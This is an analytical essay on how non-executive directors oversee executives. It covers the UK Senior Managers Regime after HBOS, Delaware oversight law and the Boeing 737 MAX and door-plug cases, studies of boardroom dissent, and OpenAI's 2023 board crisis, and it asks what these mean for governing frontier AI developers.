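By the time the commission reported on HBOS in 2013, the FSA had penalised only one member of the bank's board, Cummings. It fined him £500,000 in 2012 and banned him from senior banking jobs, according to Littleton Chambers' *HBOS report*. *Report into the FSA’s enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS*, by the barrister Andrew Green (2015), examined how the FSA had made its enforcement decisions. Green told the Treasury Committee that the main reason for the FSA's reluctance to pursue senior bankers was probably "a real concern within enforcement about losing cases".

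Collective decisions made cases against individuals hard to win. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the final report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, described an "accountability firewall" in which regulators could hold no one responsible for a decision because everyone had agreed to it. The report also concluded that non-executives in banks "lacked the capacity or incentives to challenge the executives". It proposed giving every key responsibility to a named person, making the chair personally responsible for effective challenge by non-executives, and giving heads of risk direct access to the board.

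The result was the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Under the regime, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a listed senior role. The regulators first planned to include more non-executives, but they narrowed the list after objections, as Mondaq's *UK regulators refine the scope of the senior managers regime* describes. According to the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2017), the non-executive roles on the list are:

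- chair of the board
- senior independent director
- chairs of the audit, risk, remuneration and nomination committees

For each of these people, the bank writes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is responsible for. The bank sends it to the regulators with the application for approval and updates it when the role changes significantly. These statements make it hard for anyone to claim after a failure that the matter was a colleague's responsibility.

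The statement matters because of the duty of responsibility in section 66B(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it shows that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. The commission had wanted senior managers to prove that they had acted reasonably. Parliament at first agreed, but later moved the burden of proof back to the regulator.

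Suppose a bank breaks a rule on controlling its lending risk. The chair of the risk committee is responsible for overseeing risk, not for making loans, so one bad loan would not put them in breach. They would be in much more trouble if the committee had received three reports that the controls were failing and followed up none of them.

Ordinary non-executives, who hold none of the listed chair roles, need no regulatory approval and have no statement of responsibilities. The bank checks their fitness itself and notifies the regulators, as the Building Societies Association explained in *Our response to further consultation on strengthening accountability in banking*. The duty of responsibility does not apply to them, but basic conduct rules do, including one to act with due skill, care and diligence.

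### Enforcement against non-executives

The regulators have punished few senior managers of any kind. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers, according to its *Freedom of Information* response, when the regime covered tens of thousands of firms. The law firm HSF Kramer reported in 2024 that since 2022 the FCA had taken action in two such cases and closed 28 without action. The FCA's chair told a parliamentary committee that it had previously investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door", which accounts for some of the closures.

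Neither of those two cases involved a non-executive. According to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, they concerned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, and Paul Steel, a financial adviser.

In April 2025, the PRA fined George Jay Hambro, an ordinary non-executive director of Wyelands Bank, £72,000 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence between 2017 and 2020 (PRA, 2025). Among other things, he had proposed transactions with companies in the GFG Alliance, a business group linked to the bank's owner, without informing the full board, according to Linklaters' *PRA Hambro Wyelands fine*. The PRA tripled part of the penalty calculation for deterrence. Wyelands' former chief executive had earlier been fined £118,808 in what was only the third successful case against a senior manager under the conduct rules, according to JD Supra's *Former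 chief executive of bank fined*.

Two other penalties concern conduct from before the regime. The FCA fined Angela Burns £20,000 and banned her from non-executive roles over conflicts of interest at two mutual societies (MoneyAge, *Non-exec director banned by FCA over conflict of interest*). It also banned Paul Flowers, a former chair of the Co-operative Bank, over his personal conduct (MoneyAge, *FCA bans former Co-operative Bank chair from financial services industry*). Hambro's best-documented failing was bypassing his board. None of these cases closely resembles HBOS, where the complaint was that non-executives attended meetings but did not challenge the executives.

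### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed to simplify the regime, and they now aim to halve the burden it places on firms. The regulators published the first changes on 22 April 2026. Most took effect two days later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). The changes are mainly administrative, such as those to criminal record checks and temporary cover for absent senior managers.

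The second phase could matter more to non-executives. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government said it would let regulators choose some senior roles for which a bank could do its own checks and simply notify the regulators. It would also take the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities out of the Act and leave them to the regulators' rulebooks. These changes need legislation, and HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government has included them in its financial services legislation.

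People appointed by notification would still be senior managers with the same duties. But some respondents warned the Treasury that firms might make unsuitable appointments under internal pressure, for example from a parent company. This is a particular danger for non-executive roles, because the people who would gain most from a docile risk committee chair may also choose the chair.

### Is the regime any good?

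The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* repeated the commission's warning that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned", which is the argument for naming individuals. A committee chair who may have to explain a failure to a regulator has a selfish reason to insist on evidence, and can tell a chief executive so without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

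An outvoted director can also go to the regulator. Senior managers must disclose information that the regulators would reasonably expect to know, so a risk committee chair who reports a serious problem is doing their job. The PRA can then order the bank to hold more capital or restrict part of its business.

Critics point mainly to the small number of penalties. In Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*, the head of the consultancy Bovill said regulators were failing to use their powers. A low count is weak evidence either way, since a regime that deterred everyone would also produce few cases. But directors can also see that penalties are rare, and a threat that regulators hardly ever carry out probably deters them less.

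Personal liability may also make directors cautious in an unhelpful way. The legal test is whether they took reasonable steps, so they have an incentive to collect minutes and reports showing that they did. HBOS failed despite having plenty of minutes and reports.

Several firms told HM Treasury that the regime deters candidates from abroad, especially Americans. Suitable people were hard to find even before the regime existed. Stevenson said his search for non-executives who understood banking had been long and hard because senior people at other large banks had conflicts of interest. The regulators thought he should have considered people less senior than former top executives. An AI developer that wants a director who understands frontier models would face much the same problem, since many of the best candidates work for its rivals.

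A regulator is also useful only if it is willing to act. The FSA received the Blue Books every month, but it relied heavily on HBOS's own management and did not think its job was to criticise a bank's business model.

### What the chair of a bank's risk committee has

The table lists what this person has that a non-executive governed only by company law lacks. A developer could adopt the first three items on its own.

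| What the risk committee chair has | Would an AI developer need a regulator to copy it? |
|---|---|
| A written statement of their personal responsibilities | No. The board could put one in a letter of appointment. |
| A committee with time set aside for risk | No. The board could create one. |
| Direct access to the head of risk, and a duty to protect that person's independence | No. The board could grant both. |
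| Approval by an outside authority that can refuse the appointment | Yes, for approval with legal force. |
| The prospect of a fine or an industry ban for not taking reasonable steps | Yes. |
| A supervisor who can order the company to act on a warning | Yes. |
| A successor who also needs approval | Yes, for approval with legal force. |

A developer could imitate some of the last four through private arrangements. Its articles could require an outside body to approve the chair of its safety committee, and let the chair take complaints to that body. But the body would have only the powers the company gave it, and shareholders with enough votes could amend the articles. No contract could ban a director from working for other developers.

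Even with all seven, the risk committee chair has one vote and no veto, and shareholders can still remove them under section 168. Removing a difficult chair is less useful to an owner if the regulator must approve a friendlier replacement. That protection would weaken if the regulators required only notification of the appointment.

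## Boeing and the duty of oversight in Delaware law

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors are not subject to UK company law or to a bank regulator. The closest equivalent in Delaware law is the duty of oversight, which applies to both executive and non-executive directors. Shareholders enforce it by suing, usually after something has gone badly wrong.

### Why carelessness is not enough

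Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try to make sure news of such problems reaches them. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

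In Stone v Ritter in 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the approach to the duty of oversight that Chancellor William Allen had set out in Caremark in 1996. Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In both cases, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The court treated the breach as disloyalty to the company, which is more serious than carelessness.

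A director acts in bad faith by doing nothing despite knowing that the board gets no safety reports and that it should. Skimming a safety report and missing a warning is careless, but Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that even gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness, falls short of bad faith. Delaware judges worry that a looser test would lead them to second-guess business decisions with hindsight.

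Shareholders also have a practical reason for having to prove bad faith. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's company statute lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large Delaware companies have such a clause, so proving that a director was careless usually wins no money.

For years courts dismissed most oversight claims early. That began to change with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell, a private company that made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria contaminated some of its ice cream, and three people died. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, Blue Bell recalled all its products, temporarily closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers.

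The shareholders alleged that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports but passed only favourable ones to the board. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to an ice-cream maker and the board had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

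The case was the first oversight claim to reach trial. The trial ended in March 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still called a win for the directors "highly probable".

### What Boeing's board monitored before the crashes

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in flight, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if the sensor failed, the software could force a plane that was flying normally into a dive. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killing 189 people, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

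Shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) had to decide only whether the case could proceed, so she took the shareholders' detailed allegations as true. Boeing later settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. But before suing, the shareholders had used their right to inspect company records and obtained more than 44,000 documents. If these contained no evidence that the board had done something, Zurn inferred that no such evidence existed.

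Boeing's board had five committees, none of them responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never discussed the MAX's safety from the plane's development until its grounding. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

In August 2011 the board approved the MAX. According to three people who were there, no director asked whether larger engines would make the plane less safe. The directors asked about schedules, staff and penalties in customer contracts, then gave the chief executive authority to finish the plane without coming back to them.

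Boeing's engineers had an internal body that reviewed safety concerns, but it had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the MAX factory wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane, but the directors never heard about it.

### What the board did between the crashes and afterwards

Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chair, first wrote to the directors a week after the Lion Air crash. He told them the MAX was safe and said nothing about MCAS. Meanwhile the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that without a fix the fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis, but management did not brief the board on this risk.

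But the directors had other sources of information. On 12 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system, and Arthur Collins, a director, sent Muilenburg a summary of the news. Muilenburg told the board that the article was false, and the directors accepted this. Their first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional, and nobody took minutes. At the regular December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other things, and five minutes on eight "watch items", including delays to MAX deliveries.

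In February 2019 Boeing's board decided to put off any investigation until regulators had finished theirs. The second crash came two weeks later. Three days after that, the FAA grounded the MAX over Boeing's objections. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021), the board considered grounding the plane only after the FAA had done so.

Collins then proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality and safety. He recalled that when he served on the board of Medtronic, a medical-device company, every meeting began with product safety, before anyone discussed money. In April the Boeing board spent more than two hours on the MAX and created a temporary committee to examine how the company designed and built its planes. More than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions had only one director present. The board created a permanent Aerospace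 Safety Committee in August and replaced Muilenburg in December.

### The ruling and the settlement

Zurn allowed the main claim to continue on both grounds. The shareholders alleged that the board had failed to set up any system for monitoring aircraft safety, and had then ignored the obvious warning of the first crash. She rejected compliance with FAA rules as a defence, because a regulator's approval of a plane did not show that the directors were monitoring its safety themselves.

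To show bad faith, the shareholders also needed evidence that the directors knew they were falling short. Collins's email helped, since it showed that he knew what proper oversight looked like. So did press interviews by David Calhoun, the lead director, who claimed that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Neither was true, and Zurn thought the false claims showed that Calhoun, at least, knew what the board should have been doing. (Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025, mainly to formal board materials, so emails like Collins's may now be harder to get.)

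The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing. Their insurers paid all of it, according to ISS, a firm that advises investors.

Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to have at least three such directors, and to amend its bylaws to bar the chief executive from also chairing the board. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by the shareholders' lawyers, also lists a five-year ombudsperson programme for employees with safety concerns. Zurn's 2026 opinion includes the Aerospace Safety Committee among the settlement's reforms, but Boeing had created it two years before the settlement. The crashes and the lawsuits probably both contributed to the changes, and their effects are hard to separate.

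### The same court and a better-informed board

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never put them back. Nobody had inspected the job or recorded the removal. Everyone survived. Shareholders sued again, and the case came before the same judge.

This time the directors had been monitoring safety. They discussed it at every board meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It also met within a day of the accident. The shareholders used 95 pages of their complaint to describe warnings that had reached the board. In August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case, partly because she did not want to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

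One of those warnings concerned workers who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. In 2023 management told the audit committee that the problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that management's efforts to fix it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw that management was working on the risk and saw no sign that the board had to step in. The defendants' lawyers, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, report that she dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot file the claim again.

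The two rulings are consistent. Under them, the duty of oversight gives directors a strong reason to obtain information, the second of the five conditions for enforcement, but much less reason to overrule executives who report a problem and say they are dealing with it. A board can therefore meet the duty even while the company produces planes with missing bolts.

The court's restraint also protects directors who stand up to executives. In a 2026 case about Market Basket, a grocery chain, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster upheld the board's dismissal of a chief executive who had resisted its oversight for years, according to Akin Gump. Delaware judges presume that directors act in good faith whether they remove a chief executive or keep one.

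### Liability shields in Delaware and the UK

Section 232 of the UK Companies Act voids any provision that would excuse a director from liability to the company for negligence or breach of duty. A British company therefore cannot adopt the kind of liability waiver that Delaware's section 102(b)(7) allows, but it can buy insurance for its directors.

On paper, a British non-executive has more reason to be careful than a Delaware one. Under the UK test of care and skill, missing an obvious gap in a list of safety tests could cost them money even if they acted honestly. The same mistake would normally cost a Delaware non-executive nothing, because they mainly need to make sure that a reporting system exists and not knowingly ignore its reports.

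Protecting directors from personal liability for carelessness has real advantages. A scientist with modest savings can join the board of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without risking financial ruin for overlooking one paragraph in a document. The protection may also free directors to vote against a profitable launch, because they would be no more liable for a careless decision to delay than for a careless decision to release.

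Delaware law gives executives less protection than non-executive directors. In 2022 it extended directors' protection from damages to senior officers, but not for claims that belong to the company. A company can still recover damages from its chief executive for gross negligence in running it, even when its non-executive directors are immune.

Despite the stricter UK rule, claims against non-executives are probably rarer in Britain than in the United States, at least at listed companies. A shareholder who brings a derivative claim in England needs a court's permission and usually has to pay much of the other side's legal costs if the claim fails. In the United States each side normally pays its own costs, and lawyers often take shareholder cases for a share of any recovery.

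A British non-executive director faces a stricter rule that people seldom use, while an American one faces more lawsuits but is protected from most of them. Insurance usually covers the remaining liability in both countries. Fear of public embarrassment probably influences both directors more than fear of paying damages.

### What public benefit corporation law adds

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on safety if they think it will benefit shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh shareholders' interests, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. A non-executive at a PBC who wants to delay a model can therefore cite the danger to the public as a reason, without having to show that the delay will benefit shareholders.

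But PBC law does not tell directors how to balance competing interests. A decision meets the requirement if it is informed, disinterested and not one that every person of sound judgement would reject. Two boards with the same test results could therefore lawfully make opposite decisions about the same model.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Members of the public cannot sue. At a private developer worth $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion of shares, and investors with that much at stake may want a model released more than anyone.

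Failing to strike a proper balance does not count as bad faith for the purposes of the liability shield, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A developer could write its charter to make directors liable for ignoring its public purpose, though it would probably find recruiting them harder. OpenAI's directors also have a special duty on safety, which comes from the company's own arrangements and not from general public benefit corporation law.

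### Could ignoring a safety framework be bad faith?

Suppose a Delaware developer's board approves a safety framework that promises certain tests before every release. Executives then release a model without running the tests, and the model causes a disaster that costs the company billions. Could shareholders hold the non-executive directors liable?

The main argument against liability is that a voluntary promise is not a law. In her 2026 opinion, Zurn separated legal risk from business risk. Directors may not let the company knowingly break the law, but they have wide discretion over which commercial risks to take. She cited a 2022 case, Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v Bingle, in which the court treated spending on protection against criminals as a business decision unless a law dictated otherwise. An AI developer's directors could likewise describe safeguards against misuse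 of its models as a business decision. In Marchand and in Boeing's crashes, by contrast, regulators already had rules on the dangers involved.

Bad faith in Delaware law is broader than lawbreaking. It includes a "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", and a board that approves a framework has put some of its responsibilities in writing. Calhoun's interviews counted against him because they showed that he knew what oversight required. A published framework could likewise count against directors who approved it and then never asked whether anyone was following it. The judge in Bingle could also imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for ignoring a business risk, although no Delaware court had yet found one.

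The answer probably depends on what the directors did:

- **They never arranged to find out whether staff had run the tests.** This is the shareholders' best case, because it resembles Blue Bell and Boeing before the crashes. The directors would have trouble denying that safety was mission critical after approving a document that said so.
- **They learned that staff had skipped the tests and did nothing.** This is closer to Boeing after the Lion Air crash, but shareholders would still have to show that the warning pointed to a breach of law or a serious disaster.
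- **They debated the tests and openly voted to drop them.** A court would probably treat this as a business decision, however unwise it looked later.
- **The chief executive told them that staff had run the tests.** The non-executives would probably be safe unless they had reason to doubt it. The chief executive would not be.

If a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, skipping a test breaks the law as well as a promise, and directors who knowingly allow it lose most of the protection that courts give business decisions. The company may also break securities law if it misleads investors about its tests. In the door-plug affair, a federal court refused to dismiss securities claims over Boeing's disclosures, even though the oversight claims failed in Delaware.

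## How often outside directors oppose management

A board can legally overrule its executives, but outsiders rarely learn how often it does, because most companies keep their minutes and votes private. A few researchers have obtained evidence. Two read confidential minutes, others collected votes in China, where listed companies must publish dissent, and a team in England sat in on health service board meetings.

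### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

For *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Each company supplied a year of minutes from the period 2007 to 2009. According to an earlier version of the paper (2011), Schwartz-Ziv went through 4,758 pages by hand, covering 402 board and committee meetings. For each of 2,459 items she recorded, among other things, whether the board's decision matched the chief executive's proposal and whether directors asked for more information.

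The boards went against the chief executive in about 2.5% of decisions, rejecting the proposal outright in 0.9% and departing from part of it in another 1.5%. They asked for more information or a later update on 8% of items, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings. That figure is high partly because the average meeting covered about six items and a request for one more report was enough to count.

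In 99% of cases the board had a single proposal to accept or reject. Directors fully or partly rejected 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits, but only 1% of those on business issues.

Some important decisions never came to a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about the negotiations, chose the new partner and then told the directors, who voted only on the legal papers two meetings later. The choice reached the board as an update, so it does not appear among the decisions directors could have opposed. An AI developer's chief executive could handle a model release the same way if no rule required the board's consent.

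These companies were unusual in that their directors were appointed by government ministers and earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with more money at stake to be more active. But they also pointed to older interview studies of large listed companies, in which directors likewise avoided confronting the chief executive.

### Recorded dissent in China

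Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose the name and reasons of any independent director who votes against a proposal or abstains. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), gathered these cases from annual reports for 2004 to 2012. They found 859 contested proposals, at roughly 0.6% of all board meetings. Only one independent director dissented in about two-thirds of the cases. 92% of the proposals passed anyway, which is unsurprising because only three of the nine members on a typical board were independent.

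*Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended the period to 2019 and covered 3,728 companies. It found that directors dissented on 0.27% of proposals. The working paper, *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022), gives the count as 2,394 out of 878,193.

The Chinese rate is far below the Israeli one, partly because a Chinese director who votes no also alerts the public. Share prices fell by about 2% to 2.6% around the announcement of a dissent, banks lent the companies less, and the securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. Dissenters rarely stopped a proposal themselves, but their votes warned people who could put pressure on the company, and a confidential dissenting vote at an AI developer would not do that.

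To find out who dissents, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted differently on the same proposal. Differences between companies, or between good and bad proposals, therefore could not explain the results. Several kinds of director were more likely to dissent:

- **Directors in their second term.** Chinese rules allowed only two consecutive three-year terms, so these directors had no reappointment to lose.
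- **Directors with a reputation outside the company.** They had more press coverage or more seats on other boards. Among these well-known directors, the younger ones dissented more.
- **Lawyers.** Their odds of dissenting were nearly twice those of a mixed group that included consultants, engineers and retired people. Chairs and chief executives of other companies dissented least.
- **Directors without social ties to the company's leaders.** Ties included a shared home town, university or former employer.

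The finding about second terms supports including protection from removal among the five conditions, though the effect was moderate. On contested proposals, being in a first term lowered a director's chance of dissenting by about five percentage points, from an average of 34%.

Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the colleagues who had voted yes. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their terms ended (10.7%, compared with 7.1% of the others). Jiang and colleagues could not prove that dissent caused these departures, but dissenters were not leaving their other boards any faster, which makes it less likely that they were winding down their careers.

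Dissenters were also rewarded, gaining an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than their colleagues over the next three years. When regulators punished a company, they were less likely to penalize directors who had dissented. However, another Chinese study, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships and got no long-run reward. A director who opposes a chief executive therefore probably can't count on being offered seats at other companies.

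Fear of punishment can also change votes. Ding and colleagues studied directors who had once served with someone whom regulators later penalised for negligence at a different company. They compared these directors with unconnected directors on the same board in the same quarter. After the penalty, the connected directors became about half a percentage point more likely to dissent, a large increase given the average dissent rate of 0.27%. The effect was still present five years later.

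This is some of the better evidence that personal penalties make directors more willing to challenge executives, which is the theory behind Britain's Senior Managers Regime. It also suggests that regulators need to make penalties visible to other directors. Even so, the predicted rate of dissent among the connected directors stayed below 1%.

### Questions in British boardrooms

British companies do not have to publish directors' votes, so the evidence is mainly about how directors talk. For *Interaction between non-executive and executive directors* (2015), Sheaff, Endacott and colleagues observed 24 meetings at eight National Health Service trusts in England in 2008 and 2009. Trusts are public bodies that run or pay for health services, and their boards include both executives and non-executives.

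Sheaff and colleagues sorted the non-executives' questions by the response each speaker seemed to want. Some questions were supportive. In others, the non-executives sought lessons from past problems, a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, a comparison of options, ideas for future strategy, or further work from the executives. The researchers concluded that the questioning looked more like active governance than rubber-stamping, although behaviour varied. They also thought that the trusts might need other means of public accountability.

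The study is a useful addition to the voting figures because a director who never votes no may still ask hard questions. But the researchers could attend the private part of meetings at only five of the eight trusts, and directors may behave differently when the public can watch. Hospital boards also have no shareholders who want a profitable product launch.

In another study, *Conflict and Tension in UK Boardrooms*, directors described tension as inevitable and essential to an effective board. Their opinion of conflict may not reflect how often they start it.

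### Why votes are a poor measure of influence

Recorded dissent doesn't capture the influence directors have before a vote. Executives can withdraw a proposal that is likely to be defeated, or rewrite it until the directors accept it. The minutes will then either show unanimous approval or not mention the proposal. At HBOS, for example, contested items often went back to the business before the board met.

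Jiang and colleagues found indirect evidence that executives anticipate objections. Among directors voting on the same proposal, those in their second term dissented more. When the researchers compared directors across different companies and proposals, the pattern reversed slightly. They inferred that managers were less likely to put forward a dubious proposal if they expected directors to oppose it. If so, the most effective directors could be among those who dissent least.

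Voting records also don't show the pressure directors put on the chief executive. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year of the study. At least two of those departures looked voluntary from outside, although the board had forced them. In one case, performance had deteriorated so far that the chief executive stopped reporting the figures to the board. Directors told him several times that they no longer thought he was right for the job, and he found another job. The company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Few boards dismiss a chief executive as openly as OpenAI's did in 2023.

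Directors can also vote unanimously after losing a dispute with management. Two of the Israeli boards wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One insisted on them. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget. The minutes of many other meetings show directors arguing against a proposal and then voting for it.

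Recorded opposition can also overstate directors' influence. Most contested proposals in China passed, and a director may vote no mainly to have a record of dissent if regulators investigate later. Ding and colleagues doubt that such self-protection explains their results, because companies with a connected director were afterwards about 0.8 percentage points less likely to receive a regulatory penalty, from a baseline of 1.82%. This suggests that monitoring improved, although some directors may still have voted no to protect themselves.

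The Israeli figures for active behaviour should be read with similar care. One board spent parts of two meetings deciding which employees should get company cars and what type of car they should get, and this counted as a major initiative. The minutes also do not always show whether managers supplied the information that directors requested.

### When outside directors improve results

Opposing executives often does not necessarily make a board better, because the directors may be wrong. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, but worsened it at companies where this was difficult.

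To establish this, Duchin and colleagues needed companies that had changed their boards for some reason other than performance. A simple comparison of boards would not have been enough, because a struggling company may recruit outside directors to reassure investors, and those directors would then be associated with poor results they had not caused.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed US companies to have audit committees made up only of independent directors, and stock exchanges soon required most of the board to be independent. Some companies already met the rules, while others had to change. Duchin and colleagues' 2007 draft, which used data on 2,897 companies, describes the comparison between these two groups in more detail. About 36% of the companies would not have met the audit committee rule in 2000. By 2005, they had raised their share of outside directors by about 11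 percentage points more than the rest.

The researchers used a technique called instrumental variables. They predicted each board's change from the company's earlier failure to meet the rule, then estimated how performance responded to the predicted change. This works only if the earlier failure affected later performance solely through the board. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because the same law also changed accounting and auditing rules, which may have affected some companies more than others.

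The draft used analysts' earnings forecasts to measure how hard it was for outsiders to get information about a company. It treated information as easy to get if many analysts followed the company, their forecasts were accurate, and they agreed with one another. In the draft, raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points increased return on assets, a measure of profitability, by about 2.9 percentage points at companies where information was easy to get, and reduced it by about 3.9 points where information was hard to get. These effects largely cancelled out on average, which may be why earlier researchers had found no clear benefit or harm.

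Later work complicates the result. Tosun, in *Changes in Corporate Governance*, studied US companies from 1998 to 2009 and found that those forced to make their boards more independent had lower profitability and sales growth. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* found that the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed after regulation made some boards more independent, and concluded that companies can alter their transparency to suit their directors' needs. Companies therefore partly choose how hard it is for outside directors to get information.

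### Technical and fast-changing risks

None of these studies covers frontier AI developers, and some of their numbers should not be applied to them. Analysts' forecasts measure how hard it is to predict a company's earnings. A developer's revenue could be quite predictable even if hardly anyone outside its research teams understands the dangers of its model. Duchin and colleagues also judged directors by financial performance, but a director who enforces a safety commitment may deliberately reduce profits.

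The mechanism probably does carry over to AI developers. Directors who cannot easily learn what a test found will either defer to the people who ran it or risk objecting to the wrong thing. It takes a director almost no effort to learn whether a company met a promised deadline, but much more to learn whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The speed of AI development makes it even harder for directors to oppose management. A survey that Jiang and colleagues cite found that Chinese listed companies held an average of 7.4 board meetings a year, or one about every seven weeks. At one Israeli company, directors refused to approve an expensive early-retirement plan until they received more information, which came at the next meeting. That delay was sensible for a retirement plan, but an AI developer's executives would fight much harder against a similar delay to a launch, and by the next meeting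 the directors might need to learn about a newer model.

Most board business is routine, and the researchers could not tell how many of the proposals deserved opposition, so the 2.5% figure does not estimate the chance that a board would stop an unsafe release. Directors might be much more assertive about a catastrophic risk than about a purchasing contract, but the available evidence gives only modest support for this. In China, dissent was more common at companies that dealt heavily with their own insiders, a known danger sign. However, a substantial increase in one measure of those dealings raised the chance of any dissent during a year only from 3% to about 3.6%.

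A developer can make information easier for its directors to get by giving them their own technical advisers. In *NEDs reimagined* (2026), a commission on non-executives convened by the Institute of Directors, a British professional body, recommended something similar for companies generally. It called for boards to set aside resources so that non-executives can find information and carry out analysis without relying solely on management. It noted that the British code already provides for such support, but that non-executives do not always get it.

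## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were set to leave the board. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, later sued Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning their charitable mission. Several people involved in the dismissal testified under oath in that case, Musk v. Altman, so outsiders now know far more about this boardroom dispute than about most.

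### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both and had six members on the day before the dismissal.

| Director | Main job | Kind of director | Signed the dismissal? | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Executive | No | Off the board until March 2024 |
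| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of its board | Executive | No | Off the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Executive | Yes | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Outside | Yes | Stayed |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Outside | Yes | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Outside | Yes | Left the board |

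The outside directors held no equity in the company, according to its announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023). They had three of the four votes needed to remove Altman, so they needed an executive to join them, and Sutskever did. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four signed the document ending Altman's employment on 16 November.

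Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said it had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

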